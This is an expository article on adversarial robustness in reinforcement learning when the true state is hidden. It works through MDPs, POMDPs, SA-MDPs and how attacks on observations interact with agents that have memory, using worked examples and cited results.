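# Adversarial robustness in reinforcement learning when the true state is hidden

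## Background: states, observations, memory and attacks

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot, and receives numerical rewards. Training adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. Adversarial robustness is the agent's ability to keep performing well when another party deliberately interferes, for example by altering its camera images. Researchers call the agent under attack the victim and the interfering party the attacker. They often simulate an attacker during training to represent the worst that faulty sensors or an unfamiliar environment could do.

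Methods of this kind usually assume that the attacker sees the environment's true state and that the victim reacts only to its latest observation. The second assumption is false for many useful agents, which observe only part of what matters and so have to remember earlier observations.

### When the agent sees the state

The standard model of the agent's problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $p(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $R(s,a)$. A state describes the environment fully enough to determine the reward for each action and the probabilities of the next state. The Markov property means that, given the current state and action, earlier ones don't improve predictions of what happens next.

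A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is a rule for acting: it gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent's aim is a high expected discounted return, the expected value of $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Discounting makes early rewards count for more and keeps an endless sum finite. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, give a handy reading of it: the discounted sum equals the expected total reward if the run ends after each step with probability $1-\gamma$. The value function $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected discounted return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$, and it satisfies a recursive equation:

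$$V^{\pi}(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{\pi}(s')\Big]$$

The value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. A finite MDP always has a policy that is best from every starting state and needs neither memory nor randomness. When an attacker alters the observations, there may be no such policy. No single policy may be best from every starting state, and the agent may need memory or randomness to do as well as possible.

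### When the agent sees only observations

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) keeps all of this but hides the state. The agent instead receives an observation $o$, drawn from an observation function $O(o \mid s)$. In some versions, the observation also depends on the last action. Kaelbling and colleagues use the example of a robot in an office building where many corridor corners look alike. A policy that uses only the latest observation must act the same way in every place that looks the same. Choosing actions at random helps somewhat because it can get the robot out of endless loops, but the robot still can't tell which floor it is on.

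What can tell them apart is the history, the sequence of observations received and actions taken so far. A rule that uses only the latest state or observation is a Markovian policy, and one that uses the history is a history-dependent policy. Histories grow with every step, so it helps to compress them, and the classical way to do so is the belief: a probability distribution $b(s)$ over the true states, given the history. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule turns the old belief $b$ into a new one:

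$$b'(s')=\frac{O(o\mid s')\sum_s p(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)}{\Pr(o\mid a,b)}$$

The sum gives the probability of each next state before the observation is taken into account, the factor $O(o \mid s')$ weights each state by how likely it makes the observation, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. If the agent's model of the environment is correct, nothing else in the history would improve its estimate of the current state, so an agent that acts well on its belief can forget the rest without doing worse.

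The best-known example is the tiger problem, from the same paper. A tiger waits behind one of two doors and a reward behind the other. Opening the right door earns 10, opening the tiger's door costs 100, and listening costs 1. Listening gives the correct side 85% of the time. At the start both sides are equally likely, so the belief in "left" is 0.50. Listening doesn't move the tiger, so only the reweighting matters. After one reading of "left" the belief is

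$$\frac{0.85\times 0.5}{0.85\times 0.5+0.15\times 0.5}=0.85$$

and after another it is

$$\frac{0.85\times 0.85}{0.85\times 0.85+0.15\times 0.15}=\frac{0.7225}{0.745}\approx 0.97.$$

Had the two readings disagreed, the belief would have gone back to exactly 0.50.

Raising the belief from 0.85 to 0.97 makes opening a door worthwhile. At 0.85, opening the door that is probably safe has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. At 0.97, the expected reward is about +6.7. The best long-run policy listens until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. This takes about 2.7 readings on average, each with a reward of −1, so the net reward is roughly +4 per door. A policy that uses only the latest reading can never exceed 85% accuracy, so it either loses at least 6.5 on average for each door it opens or listens forever.

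How much memory the agent needs depends on how accurate its sensor is. Kaelbling and colleagues find that if listening is right only 65% of the time, the agent must keep listening until it has heard one answer five more times than the other.

### How a policy stores its history

Few practical agents compute beliefs exactly. Doing so requires a correct model of the environment, and the belief is a point in a continuous space that no finite memory can hold in full. Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) also note in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* that finding an optimal POMDP policy is undecidable in the worst case. So the policy carries a simpler summary from step to step, called its memory state.

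The simplest summary is a window of the last few observations, which the agent feeds to its policy together. This is called frame stacking because the observations are often video frames. As *Beyond Sliding Windows* (2025) points out, the window always discards the oldest observation to make room for a new one, however important the old one was. Lengthening the window is a poor remedy, since very long windows made the neural networks excessively large and learning difficult in the experiments of *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces* (2025).

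A finite-state controller has a fixed number of memory states and two rules. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write these rules as an action function, which picks an action based on the memory state and the observation, and an update function, which picks the next memory state based on the same two inputs. In some versions, the action depends only on the memory state. Such a controller can carry out the tiger policy without computing probabilities, using five memory states: no lead, a lead of one on either side, and a lead of two on either side. When the lead reaches two, it opens a door and resets the count.

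What an agent stores in memory can matter more than the memory's size. In *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs*, Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff (2026) study an agent that must guess a hidden yes-or-no label. The label changes occasionally, the agent can see how long ago it last changed, and each step gives one noisy hint. A controller that counts the "yes" hints since the last change is optimal and fits in $B$ bits of memory. A window that uses the same $B$ bits to store the most recent hints does strictly worse, because two histories can have the same recent hints but different "yes" counts. The gap can be large. On shuttle, a standard test problem, a window with three bits of memory got zero reward, while Kutay and colleagues' controller got 32.9 with the same amount of memory, as much as a planner with the full belief.

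Most current agents with memory use a recurrent neural network. Its memory state is a vector of numbers, the hidden vector $h_t$, which the network recomputes at every step:

$$h_t=f(h_{t-1},o_t),\qquad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid h_t)$$

This has the same form as a finite-state controller, except that the memory takes continuous values. An early example, DRQN, replaced the stacked frames of the Atari-playing agent DQN with a recurrent layer. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (2026), DRQN matched DQN's performance and coped better with partial observability. The usual recurrent layers, LSTM and GRU, contain gates that control how much of the old vector is kept at each update. Transformers and state-space models can also serve as memory.

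In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) left the recurrent part of their agents at its random starting weights and trained only the layers around it. These agents could still recall information over hundreds of steps. A false observation could presumably stay in memory for just as long.

Hudák and colleagues also use a fact that matters for attacks: once the controller is fixed, the pair of true state and memory state has the Markov property. The true state alone is not enough to determine what is likely to happen next, because the victim's next action depends on its memory.

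### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training prepares the victim for interference by exposing it to an attacker while it learns. In its idealised form it is a maximisation over a minimisation:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu}\;V(\pi,\nu)$$

Here $\pi$ is the victim's policy, $\nu$ is the attacker's policy, and $V$ is the victim's expected return against that attacker. The inner part fixes the victim and searches for the attacker's best response, the allowed policy that reduces the victim's expected return the most. The victim's expected return against this best response is its worst-case value, and the outer part searches for the victim with the highest worst-case value. In practice, both sides are usually neural networks that learn by trial and error, and neither search is exact, so a victim may look robust in training only because the attacker was weak.

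*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas et al., 2024) divides attacks by the part of the environment they alter. An observation attack changes what the victim receives but not the environment itself. For example, a self-driving car gets a false position from its satellite receiver. An attack on the dynamics changes how the environment behaves, for example by making other cars speed up or the wheels turn further than the driving program commanded. Robust POMDPs, in which the transition or observation probabilities are themselves uncertain, overlap with both kinds of attack.

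Schott and colleagues note that a false observation affects the future only if it changes the victim's action at that step, whereas a change in the dynamics affects everything afterwards. This holds for the Markovian policies used in their formulas, but not for a victim with memory. In the tiger problem, a forged reading of "left" may not change the agent's current action, since it would have listened again anyway, but the reading stays in its count and can change its action two steps later.

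Observation attacks also make the state uncertain in environments where it used to be plain. If the sensors once delivered the true state and an attacker now edits them, the victim is in much the same position as the robot in the corridor. This is why Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, argue that a victim that uses its history can potentially earn more than any memoryless one, even though the underlying problem is an MDP. (An SA-MDP is an MDP whose attacker sees the true state and changes only what the victim observes.)

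*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) points out, however, that the result is not an ordinary POMDP, because a POMDP has fixed observation probabilities and an attacker chooses false observations to suit the situation. Bayes' rule does not protect the agent if its sensor model is wrong. Two forged readings of "left" raise the belief to 0.97, just as two genuine ones do.

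### What the attacker sees, knows and may change

Claims about robustness mean little until three things about the attacker are clear, and it is easy to run them together.

Attacks differ partly in how much of the environment the attacker sees. The attacker may see the true state, only the sensors' observation before the attack, or less than that. If the sensors deliver the whole state, the first two cases are the same. In a POMDP, they can be very different. For example, an attacker that has broken into a robot's camera feed sees the camera's view but not a map of the building.

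Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows about the victim. An attacker is usually called white-box if it has the victim's architecture and weights, and black-box if it can only watch the victim's behaviour or send it inputs. For a victim with memory, these labels don't specify whether the attacker knows the memory state, which matters because the same weights act differently in different memory states. Suppose the tiger is on the left and the attacker can forge one reading. If an honest error has already put the count one ahead on the right, a forged "right" makes the victim open the tiger's door and lose 100. If the count is zero, the same forgery only makes the victim listen again. An attacker that sees the tiger but not the count can't tell which of these will happen.

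An attacker can sometimes compute the victim's memory state. A recurrent update is normally a fixed function, so anyone with the weights, the starting vector and every perturbed observation so far can recompute the current vector. If the memory also takes in the victim's past actions, the attacker needs those too. An attacker that arrives midway through an episode, or faces a victim whose memory updates are partly random, may have to guess the memory state even with all the weights.

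*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five things an attacker may change: the environment, observations, rewards, actions and the policy. Researchers also need to limit the size of observation attacks, since an attacker that could send any observation could blind the victim. Zhang and colleagues write this limit as a perturbation set $B(s)$, which contains the perturbed observations the attacker may send when the true state is $s$. For images or sensor vectors, the set typically contains every input within a small distance $\epsilon$ of the real one.

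*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes its attacker more fully than most papers do. The attacker sees the true state in real time, knows the victim's policy and every defence in place, and changes only the victim's observations. Schott and colleagues likewise let the attacker base its actions on the state, the observation and the victim's action, but note that it could easily be restricted to partial information.

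## Why the attacker is usually given the true state

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues formalized this well-informed attacker as the SA-MDP, which much later work uses. An SA-MDP, written $(S, A, B, R, p, \gamma)$, is an ordinary MDP with states $S$ and actions $A$, plus a perturbation set $B(s)$ for each state $s$. In state $s$, the attacker sends $\nu(s)$ from $B(s)$, and the victim draws its action from $\pi(a \mid \nu(s))$. The reward and the next state still depend on the true state $s$.

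A perturbed observation in an SA-MDP is itself a state, though usually the wrong one. Without an attack the victim would see $s$ exactly, so the model cannot represent sensors that miss part of the environment.

Zhang and colleagues also assume that the attacker is deterministic, stationary and Markovian, so the same true state always leads to the same false observation, whatever happened earlier. Many attacks of the time worked this way, since they computed the perturbation from the current input and a network with fixed weights. The paper leaves attackers with memory to future work.

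### Merging the victim into the environment

The attacker's problem becomes simple once the victim's policy is fixed. Suppose the true state is $s$ and the attacker sends the perturbed observation $\tilde o$. The victim takes action $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid \tilde o)$, and the environment then moves to $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$. Adding up over all the actions the victim might take gives the probability that sending $\tilde o$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$:

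$$\hat p(s'\mid s,\tilde o)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid \tilde o)\,p(s'\mid s,a)$$

This is a transition function like that of any MDP, except that the false observation stands where the action used to be. The attacker's reward is the victim's expected reward with the sign flipped:

$$\hat r(s,\tilde o)=-\sum_a \pi(a\mid \tilde o)\,R(s,a)$$

The attacker must also choose observations from the perturbation set $B(s)$. In the proof, it can send any state, but observations outside $B(s)$ incur a penalty too large for any later gain to offset. If the victim's rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, any penalty above 100 is large enough, because an attacker that always stays within $B(s)$ can't lose more than 100.

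The victim and environment now form a single MDP, and the best policy in that MDP is the most damaging attack on this victim. Any method that solves MDPs, including ordinary reinforcement learning, will find it. As in any finite MDP, the best policy needs neither memory nor randomness. An attacker that remembered the whole episode could therefore do no more damage to a memoryless victim than the Markovian attacker assumed here.

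The victim's worst-case value satisfies the usual recursive equation with a minimum in front:

$$\underline V^{\pi}(s)=\min_{\tilde o\in B(s)}\sum_a \pi(a\mid \tilde o)\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\underline V^{\pi}(s')\Big]$$

For a small problem, a computer can solve this by setting every state's value to zero, then repeatedly trying every allowed observation in each state and keeping the lowest result. Each pass multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $\gamma$, so the values converge to a single answer.

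Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states in a ring. In each state the victim can stay or move on to the next. It earns 1 for leaving state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3. The best policy without an attacker leaves state 1 and then stays put, which is worth 100 at $\gamma=0.99$. If an attacker can show the victim any state, this policy's worst-case value is 0. The attacker shows state 2 when the victim is in state 1, so the victim stays, and shows state 1 when the victim is in state 2 or 3, so the victim moves on. Neither action earns anything. A victim that flips a coin at every step to choose its action gets 50 with or without the attacker, because its actions don't depend on what it sees.

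The derivation assumes that the victim's action depends only on $\tilde o$ and that the attacker sees $s$. If the victim has a memory, the attacker has to track the memory too. If the attacker doesn't see $s$, it faces a POMDP of its own.

### Learning the attack

Simulated robots have too many states for a table of values, so *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) trains a neural network to act in the merged MDP. The network receives the true state and outputs a perturbation. The algorithm adds the perturbation to the state, clips the result to lie in $B(s)$, and passes it to the victim. The simulator then returns a reward and the next state, and the algorithm stores the negated reward as the attacker's. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, uses these records to improve the attacker. The procedure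 requires running the victim but not access to its weights.

The strongest earlier attack on these robots was Robust Sarsa, from the 2020 paper. It estimates the return each action would bring the victim, then looks for the allowed observation that triggers the action with the lowest estimated return. Robust Sarsa makes these estimates as if the victim will act normally afterwards, whereas the learned attacker can plan a series of deceptions. The scores below are average rewards per episode for victims trained without any defence.

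| Simulated robot | No attack | Robust Sarsa | Learned attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hopper | 3167 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 4472 | 1336 | 1086 |
| Ant | 5687 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 7117 | 489 | −660 |

The two negative scores reflect a different kind of failure. The HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, almost stops moving under Robust Sarsa and runs backwards under the learned attack.

Small changes to an input are known to cause errors in neural networks, but a victim without one can also be vulnerable. The same paper includes a small grid world in which the victim uses an exact table instead of a network. An attacker that can misreport the victim's position by one square repeatedly leads it into a trap. The policy was best for a victim that could trust its reported position, and it gave no protection when that position was wrong.

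### Do the reasons hold up?

The most practical reason for giving the attacker the true state is that it turns the attacker's problem into an MDP, which is tractable in theory but can still be too large to solve. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) point out in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* that the merged MDP has as many states, and as many actions, as the original environment has states. If the states are images, the attacker has to choose a whole image at every step, and learning to do this directly becomes intractable. Attacks that treat each step separately need less computation and avoid this difficulty, but they may only keep the victim from its best current action, whereas an attacker that plans ahead would steer it into states where it does badly later.

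In Sun and colleagues' own method, PA-AD, a learned "director" chooses how the victim's action probabilities should shift, and an "actor" computes the allowed perturbation that shifts them as far as possible in that direction. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, so the director picks a short list of numbers instead of an image. Sun and colleagues prove that this split can still reach the optimal attack, but it requires the attacker to have the victim's network as well as the true state.

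Seeing the true state also keeps the attacker's problem an MDP when the sensors are noisy. In *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the attacker sees the state and then the sensor's observation, and needs to remember only what it has learned during the current step.

The best argument of principle is that extra information never hurts an attacker. Compare two attackers with the same permitted changes, one of which sees everything the other sees and more. The better-informed one can ignore the extra information and copy the other's policy exactly. Its set of possible policies therefore contains all of the other's, and a minimum over a larger set can't be higher:

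$$\min_{\nu\in N_{\text{full}}}V(\pi,\nu)\;\le\;\min_{\nu\in N_{\text{partial}}}V(\pi,\nu)$$

$N_{\text{full}}$ is the set of attacker policies that see the true state, and $N_{\text{partial}}$ is the set that see only partial observations. If the victim gets a return of at least 50 against every attacker that sees the true state, it also gets at least 50 against any attacker that sees only a blurred camera image.

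The argument is correct but easy to apply too widely. It fails if the less-informed attacker is allowed to make larger changes or changes of another kind. It also fails if each attacker knows something the other doesn't, which can happen when the victim has memory, because the true state doesn't include what the victim remembers. In the tiger problem, an attacker that sees the tiger but not the victim's count can't copy one that sees the count but not the tiger, so a victim that survives the first may not survive the second.

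Giving the attacker the true state is also convenient, because a simulator already stores it as a set of variables that the training program can pass on. That is a good reason when the attacker is only a training tool, but it applies less to real attackers, who would have to get the state from somewhere. The assumption is easier to accept on benchmarks such as HalfCheetah, where the sensor readings are the full state, a list of 17 numbers.

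Finally, the limit on an attack is usually defined relative to the true state. *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a speed limit sign. The attacker may change the number but not turn the sign into a stop sign, which would be too easy to notice. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) sets one budget for all the perturbations in an episode, but still measures each one from the true state.

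This reason is the weakest, since it follows from how researchers chose to write the limit. They could instead measure the distance from the sensor's observation, and an attacker would then need only that observation to stay within the limit. The limit also doesn't have to be a distance from the real input. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* describes driving images in which changing every pixel by up to 15 steps out of 255 produces visible noise but leaves the pedestrians where they were. Its own attack, SHIFT, is designed to generate images close to ones the environment could produce, so it can remove the pedestrians. SHIFT reduces victims' rewards by more than half in various environments, but its attacker still uses the true state to judge which false image would lead to the most harmful action.

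### The attack that training finds may not be the worst

A guarantee against the best-informed attacker requires that attacker's best attack, which a trained network only approximates. Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks in 2021 for this reason. To compensate, they trained 100 to 200 attackers with different settings against each victim and reported the most damaging one.

Even a learned attacker with the true state didn't always find the worst case. One HalfCheetah victim, which had itself trained against a learned attacker, scored 2709 under the best of the new attacks and 2170 under the older Robust Sarsa. Both attackers had the true state and the same limits on their perturbations, so the learned one could have done at least as much damage. A score under attack therefore shows only that the worst case is at least that bad. The Ant victim with the 2020 paper's defence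 had looked fairly safe because its lowest score under the earlier attacks was 3412, but the learned attack reduced it to 2511.

Training against one strong attacker can also leave a victim open to much weaker interference. Belaire and colleagues tested a HalfCheetah victim trained against the attacks of Sun and colleagues. It scored 6289 without interference and 3414 under random perturbations, whose direction doesn't depend on the true state. By the copying argument, a victim secured against the best attack would not have this weakness, so the gap must come from the training.

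One way around the search is to bound the damage without finding the attack. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that a memoryless victim's loss is at most

$$2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]R_{\max}\,D$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the size of the largest reward and $D$ is the largest change, on a scale from 0 to 1, that any allowed perturbation can make to the victim's action probabilities. The bound is very loose. At $\gamma=0.99$ the factor in front of $D$ is about 19,800 times $R_{\max}$, while no two policies can differ in return by more than 200 times $R_{\max}$. The formula therefore gives no information unless $D$ is below about 1%. Its main use has been as a guide to training: the defence in the 2020 paper, SA-PPO for robots, penalises the victim for changing its actions within $B(s)$.

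### Too much caution

A victim prepared for an attacker that sees the true state may earn a much lower return when no such attacker is present. The coin-flipping policy in the three-state ring is an extreme case, since it makes the attacker powerless but halves the ordinary return. In the 2021 tests on HalfCheetah, the SA-PPO victim scored 3028 under the strongest attack, while the undefended victim fell to −660. Without an attack, the SA-PPO victim scored only 3632, compared with 7117 for the undefended one. On Hopper, however, the defended victim scored higher than the undefended one even without an attack, at 3705 against 3167.

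Belaire and colleagues write that methods which maximise the worst-case value "can be extremely conservative". Their method instead minimises an approximation of regret, which is the difference between what a policy earns without an attacker and what it earns with one.

Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, keep the attacker but limit the damage it can do. In their example, if the attacker blinds the victim in an open field, the victim can recover and learn something from it. On a narrow bridge, the same attack may make crossing impossible, and if the bridge is the only route to the goal, the victim gets no reward to learn from. An attack of fixed strength is therefore likely to be too weak in the field or too strong on the bridge.

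Their rule is that an attack must leave a fraction $\alpha$ of the possible loss recoverable. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the best return available after taking action $a$ in state $s$ without an attack, $Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)$ the same under the worst attack, and $Q_{\xi}(s,a)$ the best return for a policy that has adapted to attack $\xi$. The attack is allowed if

$$Q_{\xi}(s,a)\ge Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)+\alpha\big[Q(s,a)-Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big]$$

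If the two extremes are 100 and 0 and $\alpha$ is 0.6, a return of 60 must remain achievable. In practice these best returns are unknown, so a network estimates them for a slowly updated copy of the victim, which makes the rule approximate. An existing attack method chooses the perturbation's direction, and the algorithm sets its strength from the network's estimates. The strength can be high in the field and low on the bridge.

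Schott and colleagues tested the method on HalfCheetah with observation attacks, using three training runs per setting. Victims trained at one fixed attack strength did well against that strength but poorly against much weaker or stronger attacks. Training with random strengths gave broader protection. Setting $\alpha=0.6$ worked best, beating random strengths at every level of attack and with no attack. This suggests that some of the excess caution comes from attacking too hard in the wrong places, and that a victim can avoid it while still training against strong attacks.

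The method still depends on the true state because it sets the strength of each attack according to where the victim is. Schott and colleagues assume "for simplicity" that observations correspond one-to-one with states, and say that the approach could extend to POMDPs. Kaplowitz and colleagues give both the attacker and the victim memory, but their attacker also knows the true state. Knowing the true state gives the attacker more information than the victim's sensors provide only when several states look alike. The victim then needs memory, which the merged MDP leaves out.

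## Attacking a policy that remembers

The merged MDP works because the true state and the perturbed observation together determine how likely each of the victim's actions is. This no longer holds if the victim has a memory. In the tiger problem, the same forged reading in the same true state can lead to a penalty of 100 or almost none, depending on the victim's count. The transition probability $\hat p(s'\mid s,\tilde o)$ therefore has no single value. Averaging over the possible counts soon gives the wrong value, because each forgery changes the count and therefore the correct average.

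### Adding the memory to the attacker's state

The repair is to describe the attacker's situation by a pair: the true state $s$ and the victim's memory state $m$. Suppose that a victim in memory state $m$ receives $\tilde o$, takes action $a$ with probability $\pi(a\mid m,\tilde o)$, and then updates its memory to $f(m,\tilde o,a)$. Sending $\tilde o$ leads from $(s,m)$ to $(s',m')$ with probability

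$$\hat p(s',m'\mid s,m,\tilde o)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid m,\tilde o)\,p(s'\mid s,a)\,\mathbf 1[m'=f(m,\tilde o,a)]$$

The last factor is 1 if action $a$ produces memory $m'$ and 0 otherwise. (If the update is partly random, the probability of $m'$ takes its place.) The attacker's reward is again the victim's expected reward with the sign flipped. The result is an ordinary MDP, and the victim's worst-case value satisfies

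$$\underline V^{\pi}(s,m)=\min_{\tilde o\in B(s)}\sum_a \pi(a\mid m,\tilde o)\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\underline V^{\pi}\big(s',f(m,\tilde o,a)\big)\Big]$$

The minimum now covers both the immediate damage from a false observation that causes a bad action and the delayed damage from one that changes the memory so that a later false observation does more harm. If the tiger is on the left and the count is zero, one forged "right" only shifts the count, but a second makes the victim open the tiger's door. An attack that scores each forgery by its effect on the current action would give the first one no value.

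The kind of memory determines how much bigger the attacker's problem becomes. With a finite-state controller that has $|M|$ memory states, the attacker must consider $|S|\,|M|$ pairs of environment state and memory state. The tiger controller has five memory states and the tiger has two possible positions, so there are 10 pairs.

The attacker's problem is much larger when the victim uses a window of $k$ observations. The attacker chooses the latest observation, so the memory consists of the $k-1$ before it, and there are $|S|\,|O|^{k-1}$ pairs of state and memory once the window is full. In a grid of 100 cells where each observation is a reported cell, the attacker faces 100 pairs if the victim uses only the latest report, 10,000 with a window of two, and 100 million with a window of four. Storing actions in the window as well multiplies the count by $|A|^{k-1}$.

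A recurrent network's memory is a vector of continuous values, so no table can list every pair of true state and memory. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues used victims with a 64-unit LSTM. An LSTM carries two vectors from step to step, the hidden vector and the cell state, so the memory here is 128 numbers. HalfCheetah's true state adds 17, which brings the attacker's full state to 145 numbers. An exact solution is ruled out, but a neural network can easily take 145 inputs instead of 17. In practice, the attacker may find it harder to obtain the memory state than to use it.

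### The meta-MDP

The derivation so far covers attacks on observations alone. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, by McMahan, Wu and colleagues, gives a more general version that starts from a POMDP and lets the attacker change the state, the observation, the action and the reward. It divides each time step into four smaller ones. The attacker sees the state, then the sensor's observation, then the victim's action, then the reward, and may alter each before passing it on. The attacker's own state grows from $s$ to $(s,o)$, $(s,o,a)$ and $(s,o,a,r)$, then starts again from the next true state.

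McMahan and colleagues call this a meta-MDP. The attacker collects its reward only once every four small steps, so they discount each small step by $\gamma^{1/4}$, which is about 0.9975 when $\gamma$ is 0.99. The meta-MDP can also model an attacker that can change only observations, by giving it no choice at the other three steps.

Noisy or ambiguous sensors alone don't make the attacker's problem hard, as long as the attacker sees the true state and the victim reacts only to the latest observation. An environment with 100 states, 10 observations, 4 actions and 3 possible rewards gives a meta-MDP with 100 + 1,000 + 4,000 + 12,000 = 17,100 states. The meta-MDP's size is polynomial in the size of the environment, so a planner can compute the best attack in polynomial time. An attacker that doesn't know the environment or the victim's policy can learn the attack from a polynomial number of interactions.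 The result requires either a finite set of possible rewards or an attacker that leaves rewards alone.

McMahan and colleagues try this on a 10-by-10 grid where each entry into lava subtracts 20 from the return. Without an attack, the victim's return over 20 steps is 3. The attacker may act only in two corner regions, but by misreporting the victim's position there, it reduces the return to −100.

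For a victim with memory, every state of the meta-MDP also includes the victim's memory $m$. Within a step, the memory can change after the perturbed observation, after the victim chooses an action, and after the reward. The victim records the action it chose, even if the attacker replaced that action before it reached the environment. An attack on actions therefore also leaves a false record in the victim's memory.

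The bound is still polynomial, but it is weaker because it now depends on the size of the environment and the size of the victim's policy "when described explicitly as a mapping from histories to action distributions". That description can be enormous. Even with only two possible observations, there are $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, observation sequences of length 100. The recurrent layer in Zhang and colleagues' victims has about 33,000 weights, and a network of that size can assign an action to every one of those sequences. An attack algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the size of the explicit description may therefore be exponential in the length of the history.

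A cleverer construction can't always avoid this. Imagine a victim that stores $n$ bits chosen by the attacker and makes a costly mistake only if those bits satisfy a certain logical formula. A small network can do this, but finding the worst attack means finding bits that satisfy the formula, which is NP-hard in general. Special cases can still be easy, as with the five-state tiger controller. (Finding the best defence is NP-hard even when both sides are memoryless.)

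### An attacker that can't see the memory

Suppose now that the attacker sees the true state but not the memory state. The pair $(s,m)$ still determines what is likely to happen next, but the attacker sees only half of it, so it faces a POMDP of its own. To attack as well as possible, it has to keep a belief about what the victim remembers. If it sees the victim's actions, it can update this belief by Bayes' rule:

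$$b'(m')\propto\sum_m b(m)\,\pi(a\mid m,\tilde o)\,\mathbf 1[m'=f(m,\tilde o,a)]$$

An action is evidence for the memory states in which it was likely. Once the attacker knows the action, the next true state gives no further information about the memory, because it depends only on the current state $s$ and the action $a$. An attacker that can't see actions has to infer them from how the environment changes.

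Sometimes the attacker knows the victim's memory with certainty because it has enough information to recompute it. In the game studied by Kaplowitz and colleagues, the attacker sees the true state and the victim's observations and actions, so it can follow the victim's whole history. It still can't see a random choice that the victim has made privately and not yet acted on.

The black-box attacker in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (2023) can't read the victim's parameters or activations. It can still learn something about the victim's memory, but only if it keeps a record of the victim's behaviour.

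*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) defines an attacker as a function of the current state alone. This restriction does not weaken the attacker when the victim is memoryless. The paper's attack first trains a policy to earn as little reward as possible, then perturbs the victim's observations to make it imitate that policy. It reduced a memoryless Hopper policy's reward from 3290 to 112, compared with 637 for the learned attack of Zhang and colleagues. Against a victim with memory, even the best attacker that uses only the current state may do much less damage than the strongest possible attack.

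By the copying argument, a robustness score measured with such an attacker is either correct or too high. It can exceed the true worst case by the victim's entire remaining return.

### An example with two sensors

An example environment lasts 10 steps. At each step, a fair coin toss sets a new bit, 0 or 1, which is the true state. Two sensors both report it correctly unless attacked. The victim has to name the bit and earns a reward of 1 if it is right. Before the first step, it privately picks one of the sensors at random, and it copies that sensor at every step. Its memory state is the sensor it picked. At each step, the attacker overwrites one sensor's report with a bit of its choice. Rewards are not discounted, so the victim earns 10 in total without an attacker.

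| What the attacker sees | Chance that the victim is right | Expected total |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 3/4 | 7.5 |
| The true state | 1/2 | 5 |
| The memory state | 1/2 | 5 |
| The true state and past actions | 1/2 at the first step, then 0 | 0.5 |
| The true state and the memory state | 0 | 0 |

An attacker that sees nothing might always write 0 on the left sensor. Half the time, the victim is using the right sensor and gets the correct bit. The rest of the time, the victim copies the forged bit, which is correct half the time. The victim is therefore right with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4, or an average of 7.5 times in 10 steps. Any other fixed rule gives the same total.

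If the attacker sees the true state, it can ensure that the forged bit is wrong. It still doesn't know which sensor matters, so the victim is right half the time and earns 5 on average. The victim earns either 0 or 10 if the attacker keeps forging the same sensor, and exactly 5 if the attacker alternates. The average is the same in both cases, and training can't improve this attack.

An attacker that sees only the memory always overwrites the sensor that the victim copies, but it doesn't know which bit would be wrong. The bit it writes is therefore correct half the time, and the victim's expected return is again 5.

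Past actions make up for almost all of the missing information. At the first step, the attacker puts the wrong bit on the left sensor. The victim answers wrongly if it is using the left sensor and correctly if it is using the right one, so the attacker knows the memory state from then on and makes the victim wrong at all nine remaining steps. The victim's expected total is 0.5 + 9 × 0 = 0.5. An attacker that sees both the state and the memory from the start doesn't need the test step and leaves the victim with 0.

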